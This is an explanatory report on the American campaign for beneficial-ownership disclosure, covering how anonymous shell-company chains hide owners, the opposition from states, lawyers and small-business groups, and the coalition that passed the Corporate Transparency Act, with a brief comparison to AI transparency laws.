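# The fight over anonymous companies and what it suggests for AI transparency laws

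## Anonymous companies and the laws against them

An anonymous company is one whose real owner appears in no record that the authorities can readily consult. Most small private companies in the United States were anonymous until 2024, because companies are formed under state law and the states asked little or nothing about who owned them. In January 2021, after campaigners had pressed for change for more than a decade, Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act (CTA), which required most small companies to report their owners to the Treasury Department. In 2025 and 2026 the Treasury exempted almost all of them.

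The argument for such a law is that anonymous companies help criminals. A company can own a house, hold a bank account and sign a contract in its own name, so the person who controls it can do these things without being named. Kenneth Blanco, then director of the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that polices money laundering, testified on the subject to the Senate Banking Committee. His *Testimony for the Record* (Blanco, 2019) described how Bank Melli, which belongs to the Iranian government, hid its ownership of a skyscraper on Fifth Avenue in Manhattan, partly by creating two shell companies (companies with no real business of their own) in New York. At the same hearing an FBI official, D'Antuono (2019), in *Combatting Illicit Financing by Anonymous Shell Companies*, cited a United Nations estimate that crime in the United States yielded about $300 billion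 in 2010. That sum covers all crime, including crime that didn't use companies to hide money.

Investigators look for a company's beneficial owner, the living person who ultimately owns or controls it, whatever names appear on its papers. The wording goes back to the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. Its guidance, quoted by the Library of Congress (2024), refers to the "natural person(s)" who ultimately own or control a customer. Lawyers call a human being a "natural person" because the law also treats a company as a person. The word "ultimately" matters when one company owns another. If company B owns company A, B is A's legal owner, but investigators keep looking for the beneficial owner until they reach a human being.

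Anonymous companies and shell companies overlap but are not the same. A company that runs a bakery is not a shell, but it is anonymous in the sense used here if the state has no record of who owns it. Political scientist Elizabeth Meehan noted in Good Authority's *The U.S. Treasury expects millions of companies to name their owners* that companies operate anonymously for many reasons, but the main worry is that criminals use anonymous companies to hide illegal gains. Nobody can tell a bakery from a money launderer by looking at the state's files, so a law aimed at shells ended up covering millions of ordinary businesses.

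### How to make an anonymous company

Delaware is the usual example. Many companies there are limited liability companies, or LLCs, whose owners (called "members") are not personally liable for the company's debts. Under the Delaware Code's *Limited Liability Company Act*, anyone forming an LLC must file a certificate giving the company's name and the name and address of its registered agent, a person or firm in the state that accepts legal papers for the company. Anything more is optional. The official template, the Delaware Division of Corporations' *Certificate of Formation of a Limited Liability Company* (2023), fits on one page and has a signature line for an "authorized person". The filing fee is $110, up from $90 in 2020, which is the figure most press accounts give.

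The person who signs a company's certificate need not own any of the company. Delaware lets an agent sign for somebody else, and the authorization doesn't have to be in writing or filed with the state. Signing counts as swearing, under penalty of perjury, that the certificate is true. But the certificate has no line for owners, so the signer can sign truthfully without naming one. The company exists from the moment of filing. If its owner later sells it, the certificate is still accurate and nobody has to amend it.

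Other states were not much stricter. *Company Formations* (2006), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, found that most states required no ownership information when a company formed, and that only four required some information on the members of an LLC. Those members can themselves be companies, and D'Antuono testified in 2019 that no state asked new companies to name the individuals who ultimately owned or controlled them. Meehan said that getting a library card can require a person to disclose more. The Associated Press' *A quietly passed law cracks down on shell companies to combat corruption* (2021) put new company registrations at nearly two million a year across the country.

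### Three layers

A single anonymous company is a modest obstacle to investigators, because they can get a court order for the records of its agent or bank. Owners who want real secrecy set up a chain of companies, each owned by the next.

Suppose a county official named Reed has taken $2 million in bribes and wants to buy a house without Reed's name on the deed. Harbor Lane LLC, a Delaware company, buys the house. Its only owner is Quill Holdings LLC, another Delaware company, whose only owner is Tarn Limited, a foreign company that Reed owns. Filing to form the two Delaware companies costs $220 in total, and Delaware taxes them a combined $600 a year, not counting agents' fees.

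Now an investigator gets a tip about the house and starts from the bottom.

1. The deed names Harbor Lane LLC. Delaware's file on Harbor Lane has the name of its registered agent and no owner. The investigator obtains a warrant or subpoena for the agent's and the bank's records, waits, and learns that the owner is Quill Holdings LLC.
2. Delaware's file on Quill also has an agent and no owner. The investigator goes back for a second warrant or subpoena, which turns up Tarn Limited.
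3. Tarn is abroad. The investigator must now ask a foreign government for help, normally under a mutual legal assistance treaty, and if there is no such treaty the trail may end here. If the foreign authorities do cooperate, their answer is the name Reed.

Reed needed an afternoon's paperwork, while the investigator needed three rounds of legal process. Roll Call's *After 12 years of work, Congress is set to disclose hidden corporate owners* describes needing another warrant at each layer, and Blanco's list of tools also included informants, grand jury subpoenas, surveillance and witness interviews. D'Antuono said that getting records can take anywhere from a few weeks to many years. He also described a situation almost identical to the end of step 1, in which an investigator finally gets the ownership records, finds that the owner is another company, and has to start the process again. During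 that time, Reed can sell the house or put a fourth company on top of Tarn.

Reed could also make the last answer wrong by using a nominee, someone who lends their name to a company they neither own nor control. Kalman (2019) described the practice to the same committee on behalf of a coalition campaigning for ownership disclosure. A lawyer can file the papers under their own name, and some firms' only business is standing in for owners. If Reed used a lawyer as Tarn's nominee, an investigator who completed all three steps would find the lawyer, who might decline to say more.

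How much this hinders the police is open to some dispute. D'Antuono said the burden was a handicap and caused delays, and he acknowledged a 2018 Treasury risk assessment that concluded hidden ownership mostly slowed federal investigations rather than defeating them. But he said the FBI has the resources for long investigations, while state, local and tribal police often do not. Delay alone may therefore stop a local investigation.

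### What an ownership register is

An ownership register is a central government list of companies' beneficial owners, the living people behind them. Each company reports its owners, and the authorities can look them up. A former federal prosecutor told the Associated Press that tracing owners had meant subpoenaing banks and lawyers and often hitting dead ends. The news agency suggested that a register might reduce this to a few keystrokes. In the invented case, Harbor Lane would have to report Reed directly, without going through Quill and Tarn, and the investigator would finish at step 1.

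Opponents of registers have sometimes argued that other ownership records are good enough. The most familiar is the list of a company's shareholders or an LLC's members, which records its legal owners. Harbor Lane's list would correctly name only Quill Holdings LLC, which would be of little use to the investigator. Publishing such lists would not help much either, since Reed's name would appear only on Tarn's list, and not even there if a nominee were listed instead.

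Bank checks come closer to identifying the owner. Customer due diligence rules require a bank to find out who its customers are, and since FinCEN finalized a new rule in 2016 this has included the beneficial owners of corporate customers. If Harbor Lane opens an American bank account, the bank should ask about Reed. But only that bank then has Reed's name on file, so the investigator has to find out which bank it is, request the records and wait. Open Ownership's *What's in it for business?* (2023), a case study by an organization that helps governments build registers, adds that the information from banks was patchy and that asking for it could tip off the suspect. If Harbor Lane has no American account, no American bank will have asked who owns it. Blanco therefore described the bank rule as one step, and collecting owners' names when a company forms as a second. The distinction still matters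 because the duty on banks outlasted the duty on companies to report their owners.

D'Antuono gave an example of how useful the banks' files were when the law did not require them. The FBI was trying to unravel the network of Karl Lee, a Chinese businessman accused of supplying Iran's missile program through shell companies. Most of the American banks handling payments for the shells had collected no basic customer information on them. One bank happened to have collected it, and its records let the investigators start.

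A register is weak because it contains only what companies report. Reed can still lie, or report the nominee as the owner. But the lie is now an offense in itself, so a prosecutor who can show that the report was false does not have to prove the bribes first. Whether this deters people like Reed has to be measured, and it depends on whether anyone checks the entries.

Registers also differ in who may read them. Anyone can read Britain's register of company owners. The American one was confidential, though law enforcement and national security agencies could use it (Holland & Knight, 2026), and banks were to have some access for their checks. A confidential register helps investigators who already have a company in view. A public one also lets journalists and business partners look for problems on their own, but it exposes more of the private lives of owners who have done nothing wrong.

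### The American law in dates

The dates up to 2019 come from Meehan and Roll Call. Those from 2021 to August 2026 come from a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026). The last date comes from a summary by another firm, Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN's Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* (2026).

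| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| May 2008 | Senators introduce the first bill |
| October 22, 2019 | The House of Representatives passes the Corporate Transparency Act |
| January 1, 2021 | The act becomes law, as part of the yearly defense bill |
| January 1, 2024 | Companies start reporting their owners |
| March 25, 2025 | An interim Treasury rule exempts American companies |
| August 14, 2026 | A final rule makes the exemption permanent |
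| October 27, 2026 | Twenty states and the District of Columbia sue to overturn the exemption |

The exemption stays in force while the lawsuit proceeds.

### Why people concerned with AI look at this case

Several writers on AI policy have looked to older regulation for guidance. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law review article, compares a California AI safety bill with past attempts to regulate new technologies, and a report from RAND, a research institute, concluded that no earlier model of governance fits AI perfectly but that each offers lessons. The ownership law is a natural case to add because, like the AI transparency laws, it requires disclosure. The AI laws make frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, publish or report safety information, such as serious incidents and their own accounts of how they limit severe risks.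 In both cases, some of those who would have to disclose have fought the requirement. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* describes one campaign group, which does not name its own donors, pressing for more transparent AI companies, and another promoting the industry-friendly federal rules that the developer OpenAI and the investment firm a16z prefer. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) warns that transparency alone does not guarantee accountability, and the same applies to an ownership register if investigators don't use it.

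The comparison is strained because the laws differ in whom they cover and what they require. The duty to name owners fell on tens of millions of mostly small companies, each of which had to supply a few simple facts. The AI laws fall on a handful of very rich developers, which have to explain how they assess and contain danger. People who followed the ownership fight have credited its outcome to the strength of the opposition, the alliance that formed against that opposition, the scandals of the period, how each side described the problem, the deal that got the bill passed, and how easily a later administration could undo it. The question is which of these explanations fit the American record and the experience of Britain and the European Union, and how well the ones that do can predict what will happen to AI disclosure laws.

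## Who opposed disclosure, and why the bills failed from 2008 to 2016

Bills to make companies name their beneficial owners were introduced in every Congress from 2008 to 2016, but no committee approved one. The first approval came in June 2019, according to a case study by the Transparency and Accountability Initiative, a group of foundations that paid for part of the campaign for disclosure. The obvious explanation is that special interests killed the bills. A more exact version from political science predicts who will organize against a law, and it fits the earliest opponents better than the later ones.

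### Who organizes, and who pays

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that people with a common interest often do nothing about it. His dictionary article *Collective action* (2008) gives the example of farmers who would all gain from a tariff on imports. If the tariff passes, farmers who paid dues to lobby for it get the same higher price as those who paid nothing. One farmer's dues will almost certainly not decide the vote, so a farmer who thinks only of the money doesn't pay.

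The more members a group has, the smaller each one's share of the gains from lobbying. In an industry of two large firms, each gets half of whatever its own lobbying wins, which may be reason enough to lobby alone. With ten identical firms, each gets a tenth, and with a million, each gets a millionth, which is too little for any of them to bother lobbying.

Some large groups do organize, and Olson attributed this to "selective incentives", rewards or penalties that depend on whether a person contributes. A union can make membership a condition of the job. American farm organizations deduct dues from the rebates that cooperatives and insurers pay to farmers. Lawyers' associations offer members journals, referrals and insurance. A lawyer may join for the insurance, and the association can then use its staff and budget on a bill the lawyer has never heard of.

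Olson's rule about group size is disputed. Oliver (2014), in *Paradox of Group Size*, pointed out that a larger group also has more money and more potential donors, and that empirical studies often contradict the rule.

The political scientist James Q. Wilson started from the law instead of the group. According to Contemporary Thinkers' page on his 1980 book, *The Politics of Regulation*, Wilson had sent students to study government agencies because he doubted the theory that industries simply capture their regulators. The book sorts policies by whether their costs and benefits fall heavily on a few parties or thinly on many. DeLong's review of the book, *Models of Regulation* (1982), lists the four kinds of politics that result. Three of the examples below come from a Stanford Graduate School of Business slide, *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples* (2001); Social Security is a common textbook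 case.

| | Benefits go to a few | Benefits spread over many |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Costs fall on a few** | Interest-group politics (telecommunications) | Entrepreneurial politics (closing a tax loophole) |
| **Costs spread over many** | Client politics (river and harbor projects) | Majoritarian politics (Social Security) |

In client politics, a small group gains at everyone else's expense, but each of the others loses so little that hardly anyone objects. In entrepreneurial politics, a few parties stand to lose a lot and fight hard, while the many who would gain barely notice, so the law needs a politician or campaigner (the entrepreneur) to take up their cause. When both sides are small and have much at stake, they fight each other. When both sides are large and each member has little at stake, the outcome depends mostly on general opinion.

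DeLong relayed another reviewer's point that often nobody knows in advance who will bear the costs. That was true of the ownership bills, because their opponents disputed for years who would count as an owner.

### The bills

Carl Levin, a Democratic senator from Michigan, held a hearing on company ownership in November 2006 and warned the states to do more. Elaine Marshall, then North Carolina's secretary of state, whose office registers companies, asked him to hold off while the National Association of Secretaries of State (NASS) worked out a proposal. As Marshall (2009) recounts in *Testimony Before the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee*, NASS adopted one in July 2007, under which each company would name a person in the United States who could produce its list of "owners of record".

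The list would show legal owners, so it could name another company instead of a person. Adam Kaufmann, a Manhattan prosecutor, made this objection in *Written Testimony* (2009) and called the proposal of little value to law enforcement.

Levin gave up waiting in May 2008 and introduced a bill with Norm Coleman, a Republican, and Barack Obama. The bill died when that Congress ended, and in March 2009 Levin introduced it again as S. 569 with Charles Grassley and Claire McCaskill. According to the Financial Transparency Coalition's summary, *Incorporation Transparency and Law Enforcement Assistance Act* (2009), the bill would have required each state to list the beneficial owners of every company formed there, update the list yearly and hand it over under subpoena. The Senate committee held hearings that June and November. ProPublica's *S.569* lists the November hearing as the last major action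 on the bill.

Carolyn Maloney, a New York Democrat, introduced a House version in 2010 and kept reintroducing it, with the Republican Peter King as co-sponsor. Levin tried again in 2011. More bills followed in 2013 and, after Levin had left the Senate, in February 2016. Their design changed little, and they continued to leave most of the work of collecting names to the states.

### The states that would have kept the lists

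Marshall opposed S. 569 mainly because of that work. North Carolina had 548,000 registered companies and other entities. She estimated that covering only new ones would cost under $100,000, for forms and a confidential database. Covering all of them would cost nearly $390,000 for one mailing, almost $58,000 for a second letter to the 15 percent expected to ignore the first, and $150,000 a year for paper storage. Parts of the office would also need at least 50 percent more staff. These sums aren't enormous for a state, but the bill's proposed funding was a homeland security grant program, and Marshall said that money was already committed elsewhere.

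Marshall also objected that a new company has no owners at the moment of filing, so each would have to file twice. About 60 percent of North Carolina's filings came in without a formation agent, a person paid to set the company up, and the bill did not make clear who was responsible for those. Two sponsors had also said that states should check owners against the Treasury's sanctions list. The bill did not require this, but Marshall feared it would come next. Her remark that the office had never failed to meet a police request proves less, since police have little reason to ask a filing office for names it doesn't collect.

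Kaufmann suspected a financial motive. He testified that incorporation fees were a large source of revenue, and that a state that raised its standards alone would lose business to the others. The news outlet InsideSources noted in 2016 that Delaware's budget relied heavily on such fees. The risk of losing business explains well why no state acted alone, but it explains opposition to a federal law less well, because a federal law would have bound all fifty states and ended the competition between them. Delaware might still have feared that such a law would lead fewer people to form companies anywhere in the country.

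By 2016 the secretaries of state had a new argument, that Washington already had the names. NASS (2016) pointed to the form businesses use to apply for a tax number, which asks for a "responsible party", and to the coming rule on bank customers. Tax officials could not share the form with the police without a court order, but the Obama administration had proposed to lift that restriction. Elise Bean, a former Levin aide, told InsideSources that getting information out of the tax agency was "a titanic" fight. The responsible party is also not always the beneficial owner. The secretaries objected mainly to having their own offices collect the names, and most of their opposition went away once a later bill gave that job to FinCEN.

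### The lawyers

S. 569 would have made formation agents, a role lawyers often fill, a new class of "financial institution" under the money-laundering laws. In *Statement of Kevin L. Shepherd*, Shepherd (2009) said on behalf of the American Bar Association that these lawyers would have had to adopt written procedures, appoint a compliance officer, train staff and commission independent audits, as banks do, although most American lawyers work alone or in small and medium firms.

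The Treasury could then have required lawyers to file suspicious activity reports, which banks use to alert the government to customers they suspect. A lawyer would have had to report a suspected client without telling the client, and could have faced criminal penalties for failing to file. This was the most serious objection raised, because clients who expect their lawyer to report them may hide the facts or avoid asking whether a plan is legal.

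That objection applied to only one part of the bill, however. The Global Anticorruption Blog's *The Flawed and Flimsy Basis for the American Bar Association’s Opposition* (2018), a reply to the association's case against a later version, considered the two duties separately and concluded that naming a company's owners when it forms does not make a lawyer disclose confidences. As a compromise, sponsors of the 2016 House bill had excused a lawyer from the banking duties if a paid formation agent set up the company. The American Bar Association (2016) replied that this forced lawyers to hand legal work to non-lawyers and raised clients' costs. That complaint was about money and professional territory, not secrecy.

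The association also said that federal law was premature and that the states should have time to act. In its August 2008 resolution, it had acknowledged that the case for federal legislation would be stronger if they didn't. Several states did pass laws. Nevada required companies to keep a list of their owners of record and produce it within three business days when the state asked on behalf of the police, though an owner on this list, too, could be another company. Eight years later the association was still opposed, now arguing that tax forms and banks' checks on their customers had made a register unnecessary.

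### The Chamber and the small firms

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, led the corporate opposition, which Roll Call dates to the first bills. Brian O'Shea, a Chamber official, told a Senate committee in 2018 that earlier proposals had the same flaw whether they used fifty state lists of owners or one Treasury database. In his written answers to senators, *Questions for the Record from Senator Charles E. Grassley* (2018), O'Shea objected mainly to the definition of a beneficial owner.

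This objection had some merit. The 2016 House bill covered anyone who, even indirectly, had "a substantial interest in" a company or received "substantial economic benefits" from its assets. The American Bar Association warned that this wording could include lenders, creditors and contractors. A baker with a bank loan and money from a brother-in-law would have had trouble knowing whom to list, and would have had to keep the list current. The law that passed set a clearer threshold for owners, at 25 percent of the company.

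The opponents' argument about penalties was weaker. They warned that honest owners would be prosecuted over paperwork, but *The U.S. Chamber of Commerce Doesn’t Want You To Know Who Owns*, by the anti-Chamber campaigners Chamber of Commerce Watch, pointed out that the proposals punished only knowing and willful errors. That standard protects someone who forgets a form, but it does less for someone who knows about the duty and puts it off, and having to fight a federal charge is frightening even for people who would win.

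The National Federation of Independent Business (NFIB), which represents small firms, became the most stubborn opponent of disclosure. It polls its members on policy, with one vote each. Kuhlman (2023), testifying to Congress for the NFIB, cited an August 2018 ballot in which 80 percent voted against a reporting duty, 11 percent voted for it and 9 percent were undecided. The question asked whether owners should have to "file paperwork" with FinCEN each time they formed a business or changed its ownership. It did not mention crime, so the result shows that small business owners dislike paperwork but gives little evidence of how they would weigh it against catching money launderers.

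### Was this a concentrated industry?

If a disclosure law cost each owner one hour a year, the total would exceed 32 million hours, since NFIB counts more than 32 million small businesses that the CTA could reach. Yet no single owner would have reason to spend much more than an hour fighting it. The benefit, less crime, is spread even more widely. On Wilson's original grid, the CTA therefore falls under majoritarian politics, where neither side should have much of a lobby.

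The opponents had several lobbies and the supporters, at first, hardly any. Olson's selective incentives account for most of the difference. Nobody had to organize small firms against the ownership bills, because many already belonged to the NFIB or a trade association, whose lobbyists could take on one more bill with little extra work. *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a chapter from a Princeton teaching text, redraws Wilson's grid to allow for this, sorting policies by which side is organized rather than by who pays. In that version, the early bills were entrepreneurial politics, with Levin and Maloney as the entrepreneurs. The redrawn grid fits the bills better but predicts less, because it takes as given which side is organized, and that is what needed explaining.

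The chapter explains the change by arguing that politics decides who bears the burden, and the CTA supports this. Kemppainen's *The Cost of Transparency* describes the act's 23 exemptions, which covered banks, securities dealers and any company with more than 20 full-time employees, over $5 million in sales and a US office, among others. Many of the exempt firms already reported to regulators. They were also the firms best able to lobby for themselves, so the disclosure duty fell on those least able to.

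The opposition as a whole was broader than "concentrated industry" suggests. By 2012 it included manufacturers, home builders, realtors and venture capitalists. The American Bar Association's *Gatekeeper Regulations on Attorneys* later listed more than 35 small-business groups alongside the American Civil Liberties Union and FreedomWorks, a conservative campaign group. The concentrated interests in this coalition moved first. The secretaries of state set up their task force in 2007 and passed a resolution against Levin's bill in July 2008, and the bar association passed its own a month later. Members of both groups would have faced duties specific to them. The other opponents Marshall named in June 2009 were a commission on uniform state laws and the association of state legislatures, and she remarked that no one from small business seemed to be there to testify.

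It is hard to say how much the opposition mattered, because most bills in Congress die in committee whether or not anyone fights them. The bills' supporters were also weak. The FACT Coalition, the main campaign for disclosure, did not exist until 2011, and the Transparency and Accountability Initiative lists the lack of data on benefits as a barrier, along with the bar association and the NFIB. Senators who backed the bill in those years heard objections from their state's filing office, lawyers and local businesses, while ignoring it offended almost nobody. That began to change in August 2016, when an association of the largest banks, which were also Chamber members, endorsed the bill.

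## How opponents became supporters

The campaign for disclosure began with anti-corruption groups and a few members of Congress. Between 2016 and 2020 it won the support of the largest banks, the realtors, several police and prosecutors' organizations and finally the Chamber of Commerce. Together they formed a coalition, working for the same law but often for different reasons.

A bill's sponsors can win a group over in three ways. The group may gain from the law, for instance by saving money, which gives it a reason to lobby others. The sponsors may redesign the bill to remove whatever the group objected to, which gives it less to complain about but no reason to lobby. Or they may persuade the group to stay neutral, though it can later turn hostile without breaking any promise.

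| Group | Earlier position | Later position | What changed it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Largest banks | Bystanders | Backed the bill from August 2016 | Gain |
| American Bankers Association | Undecided in early 2017 | Backed a federal register | Gain and redesign |
| National Association of Realtors | Opposed | Backed disclosure in February 2018 | Gain |
| Brand owners and exporters | Bystanders | Backed disclosure publicly by June 2020 | Gain |
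| Police and prosecutors | In favor | Lobbied actively | Gain |
| Secretaries of state | Opposed | Neutral or in favor from 2019 | Redesign |
| U.S. Chamber of Commerce | Opposed | Backed the Senate bill in June 2020 | Redesign, and pressure from its bank members |
| Patrick McHenry, senior Republican on the House committee | Opposed | Held back in June 2019, fought the bill by October | Neutrality, which didn't last |
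| NFIB | Opposed | Opposed | Nothing |

### What the banks had to gain

The banks' interest came mostly from FinCEN's *Customer Due Diligence Requirements for Financial Institutions* (2016), the rule that made them find out who owned their corporate customers. Greg Baer, who ran the Clearing House Association, a lobby for 25 large commercial banks, explained the rule to a House subcommittee in *Implementation of FinCEN's Customer Due Diligence Rule* (2018). He said a bank had to identify everyone who owned 25 percent or more of the customer, directly or indirectly, plus one person with significant responsibility for controlling it. Banks had two years, until May 2018, to prepare, and Baer said they spent millions of dollars rebuilding their systems.

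The expense came partly from applying the rule to each new account rather than to each customer. A firm that handles house sales may open several escrow accounts in a day, and its bank had to reconfirm the same owners every time. FinCEN then said in guidance that a loan or certificate of deposit that renewed automatically also counted as a new account. Many of those contracts required the bank to renew without interruption, so Baer said a bank would have to violate either the guidance or the contract. Customers also wanted to know why their bank was investigating them when no other company they dealt with did.

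Smaller banks had similar worries. ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN Issues Final Customer Due Diligence Rule* (2016) quoted Rob Nichols, president of the American Bankers Association, who feared that banks would close the accounts of customers whose information was hard to get.

Baer (2019) told senators in *Outside Perspectives on the Collection of Beneficial Ownership Information* that banks had no reliable and complete outside source for checking what customers said about who owned a company. If Reed, the bribe-taking official in the invented case, told a bank that a nominee owned Harbor Lane, the bank would record the nominee as the owner. A government register could give the bank a way to check that answer, and might let it stop asking about ownership altogether.

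Baer called the bank rule a workaround. The Treasury had wanted companies to report their owners to the government, but Congress had not passed a law requiring it, so the Treasury gave the job to banks instead. The failure of the early bills helped create the lobby that backed the later ones.

The banks also objected to the anti-money-laundering rules as a whole. Roll Call reported that regulators had been imposing larger and more frequent penalties. In testimony the year before, *Examining the BSA/AML Regulatory Compliance Regime*, Baer (2017) said that fines on American banks had risen exponentially in five years, and that many punished a bank for generating too few alerts or reports when nobody had laundered any money. Banks responded by reporting almost everything. Financial firms filed nearly two million suspicious activity reports in 2016, and four banks accounted for about half of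 those from banks and credit unions. A note by the law firm Steptoe, *Banks to Push for Reform to Anti-Money Laundering Rules*, put the cost of compliance near $8 billion a year. Baer cited a similar figure, but as a forecast of worldwide spending.

The fines better explain why banks wanted the whole system rewritten than why they wanted a register of company owners, since a register would not have saved a bank from a fine for filing too few reports. The two aims came together in Congress, where some lawmakers cared about relief for banks and others about anonymous companies.

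### From bystanders to lobbyists

Gary Kalman, then director of the FACT Coalition, approached the Clearing House in 2016, and the two began working together. Baer later told Roll Call that he had been frustrated that the banks' resources were going to all the wrong places. His members were already working on the problem. In April and October 2016, the Clearing House held two closed-door meetings on money-laundering rules with about 60 experts, including senior law enforcement officials (The Clearing House, 2017). The first took place before FinCEN had finished its rule. Because the banks already saw a problem, Kalman only had to convince them that an ownership register was part of the solution.

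In the summer of 2016 Baer wrote to the bill's four sponsors to endorse it. According to American Banker's *Large banks support bid to eliminate anonymous shell companies*, he saw "no justification for allowing corporations to shield their ownership." The bill gave the states' lists to law enforcement, and Baer asked that banks be able to read them too.

The Clearing House published its recommendations for the whole system in February 2017. The one on ownership, reprinted in the National Law Review, called on Congress to require companies to report their beneficial owners when they form. In June The Clearing House endorsed the new version of Carolyn Maloney's House bill. Two Republicans, Steve Pearce and Blaine Luetkemeyer, then drafted their own bill, which closely followed the Clearing House's report, according to a lawyers' commentary on JD Supra.

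The Senate Banking Committee held hearings in January 2018. Congressional staff and lobbyists told Roll Call that the banks' recommendations had prodded the committee into scheduling them. Davis Polk's *Congress Shows Interest in Anti-Money Laundering Regulatory Reform* described one hearing at which all three witnesses supported ownership reporting. The witnesses included Baer and a lawyer for Global Financial Integrity, which belonged to the FACT Coalition. In April, Baer and Kalman testified at the same House hearing. Later that year, the Clearing House Association became part of the Bank Policy Institute (BPI), which Baer went on to lead.

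The banks' support came with conditions. By 2019 Baer was asking senators for a register that banks could rely on instead of questioning customers, that used the same definitions as the bank rule, and that was closed to the public. He argued that small businesses would then have nothing new to do, because they already gave their owners' names to a bank, and that only companies with no American bank account would face a new burden.

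That argument depended on banks no longer having to ask companies who owned them. If the bank rule stayed in force, a bakery would have to report its owners to both its bank and FinCEN, and keep FinCEN's copy up to date. The rule did stay in force, so small firms got both duties in 2024. Baer also preferred a closed register, a real drawback for some of the campaigners, whose funders count the lack of public access among the biggest barriers to progress in the United States. Small businesses raised privacy objections that also favored a closed register, so the banks were probably not the only reason it was closed.

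### Other groups with something to gain

Realtors changed sides for reasons similar to the banks'. In 2016 FinCEN had ordered title companies in some expensive cities to report who was behind companies that bought homes for cash. Open Ownership says that the largest real estate associations expected more such requirements and saw practical and political value in supporting a register. In February 2018 the National Association of Realtors reversed its earlier position in a letter to the Senate Judiciary Committee. Some people in the industry still feared more regulation.

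Companies with valuable brands had trouble finding out who was selling fakes, because a counterfeiter can sell through a shell company whose owner the brand's lawyers can't trace. The National Foreign Trade Council (NFTC), which represents large companies that trade abroad, took up the cause after long discussions with campaigners. In a letter to the Senate's leaders, USCIB, NFTC, The B Team and SafeProof (2020) wrote that existing rules let criminals in illicit trade hide behind anonymous companies. The B Team, a group of business leaders, was less of a convert than it looks, since it was a member of the FACT Coalition and received money from the same foundations.

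Police and prosecutors were never opponents, but their organizations came to work harder for disclosure. Adam Kaufmann, the Manhattan prosecutor, had argued for it as early as 2009. A campaigner told evaluators that FACT made it a priority to mobilize the Fraternal Order of Police, the National District Attorneys Association and the Society of Former FBI Agents. These groups would gain faster investigations, and they could speak to Republicans who were unreceptive to anti-corruption charities.

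FACT also recruited religious groups, investment firms that together managed $740 billion, and the Small Business Majority, an association that says it reaches 85,000 small firms. The association helped to answer the NFIB's claim to speak for small business. Credit unions and insurers joined too.

Steven Mnuchin, Treasury secretary from 2017, is harder to count as a success for the campaign. The Transparency and Accountability Initiative, the foundation group that paid for part of it, lists him among the people FACT enlisted or converted. But Roll Call reported that he supported disclosure when he took office. In May 2016, the Treasury under Obama had also urged Congress to pass a disclosure law, on the same day it announced the bank rule. FACT may have kept Mnuchin interested, but the department already supported a disclosure law.

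### Changing the bill

The secretaries of state had objected to collecting owners' names in their own offices. The bill that Pearce and Luetkemeyer offered in 2018 gave the whole job to FinCEN, and Maloney copied this into her bill for the Congress that began in January 2019. Roll Call says that the change turned the secretaries into supporters. Open Ownership, drawing on the campaigners' memories, says only that they became neutral. The Transparency and Accountability Initiative names one individual supporter, the secretary of state of Delaware, which had a lot to lose. A senior official in the same Delaware office had said in 2012 that stopping money laundering was the banks' job, according to American Banker's *Why big banks want a ban on anonymous shell companies*.

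The new design, which gave the job to FinCEN, also met two requests from the American Bankers Association. One of the group's vice presidents had told American Banker in 2017 that it would be more willing to support a bill if the federal government, instead of fifty states, collected the names, and if banks could see them.

The Chamber of Commerce took the longest to change its position. Open Ownership says that the Chamber's large bank members and companies on its board persuaded it. That probably helped, but the timing suggests it wasn't enough. The big banks endorsed disclosure in 2016, and two years later the Chamber was still objecting to the definition of an owner. In 2019, senators from both parties drafted a bill with a simpler definition. The Chamber endorsed that line of legislation in June 2020, in a letter published in the FACT Coalition's *US Chamber of Commerce Offers Historic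 Backing of Beneficial Ownership Legislation* (2020). A day later it wrote again to support putting the measure in the defense bill (FACT Coalition, *U.S. Chamber Of Commerce Sends Letter to Senate*, 2020).

By then, the Chamber's bigger members also had little to fear because the bill exempted most larger companies. The Chamber dropped its opposition but left most of the persuading to others.

### The holdouts

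The case of Patrick McHenry of North Carolina, the senior Republican on the House Financial Services Committee, shows that an opponent's neutrality can do little for a bill. Maloney withdrew her bill from a committee vote in May 2019 to negotiate with him. One remaining complaint was that an investor with stakes in many companies would have to update every company's filing after a change of address. Ann Wagner, a Missouri Republican, proposed giving each investor an identifying number, so that one update would reach all the filings. McHenry still opposed the bill but said that he had not asked other Republicans to vote against it. The committee approved it in June, with 10 of its 26 Republicans in favor.

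To attract more Republicans, the sponsors combined Maloney's bill with a package of other money-laundering reforms that the committee had passed 55 to 0. The House vote was set for October 22, and the White House was expected to issue a statement of support that morning. Clark Gascoigne of FACT began the day hoping for 80 to 90 Republican votes. He did not know that McHenry had begun to organize against the bill. FACT's allies in the police groups and at BPI found the Republicans they spoke to unexpectedly doubtful. The bill passed 249 to 173, but only 25 of nearly 200 Republicans voted for it.

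The NFIB never dropped its opposition. In June 2019 Tom Cotton, a Republican senator from Arkansas, attacked its witness at a hearing. Democratic staff members privately credited him with browbeating the group into softening its efforts, but its later actions show little sign of that. In August 2020 it led 63 small-business groups in asking Congress to drop the measure, as it announced in NFIB's *63 Small Business Groups Join In Opposition Of Reporting Burden* (2020). On December 8, the day the House voted on the final defense bill, NFIB (2020) wrote to representatives in "strong opposition" and warned of millions of hours of new paperwork.

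BPI tried to weaken the NFIB's claim to represent its members' views. It commissioned a poll in which 75 percent of small business owners, not counting those with no opinion, supported giving personal information when they formed a company. In the NFIB's own ballot, 80 percent had opposed a reporting duty. Each result supported the position of the organization behind it.

### Who paid for the lobbying

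Mancur Olson's theory predicts that the millions of people who would each gain a little from less crime won't pay for a campaign. Foundations paid for this one instead, led by the Open Society Foundations (OSF), which George Soros founded.

The type of money mattered as much as the amount. American charities may do only limited lobbying, but a "C4" organization, named after a paragraph of the tax code, can make lobbying its main work. Most of FACT's work after 2016 was lobbying. The groups told the Transparency and Accountability Initiative that only OSF gave them sustained C4 funding and that they could not have succeeded without it. They also called the British government's funding for the campaign critical.

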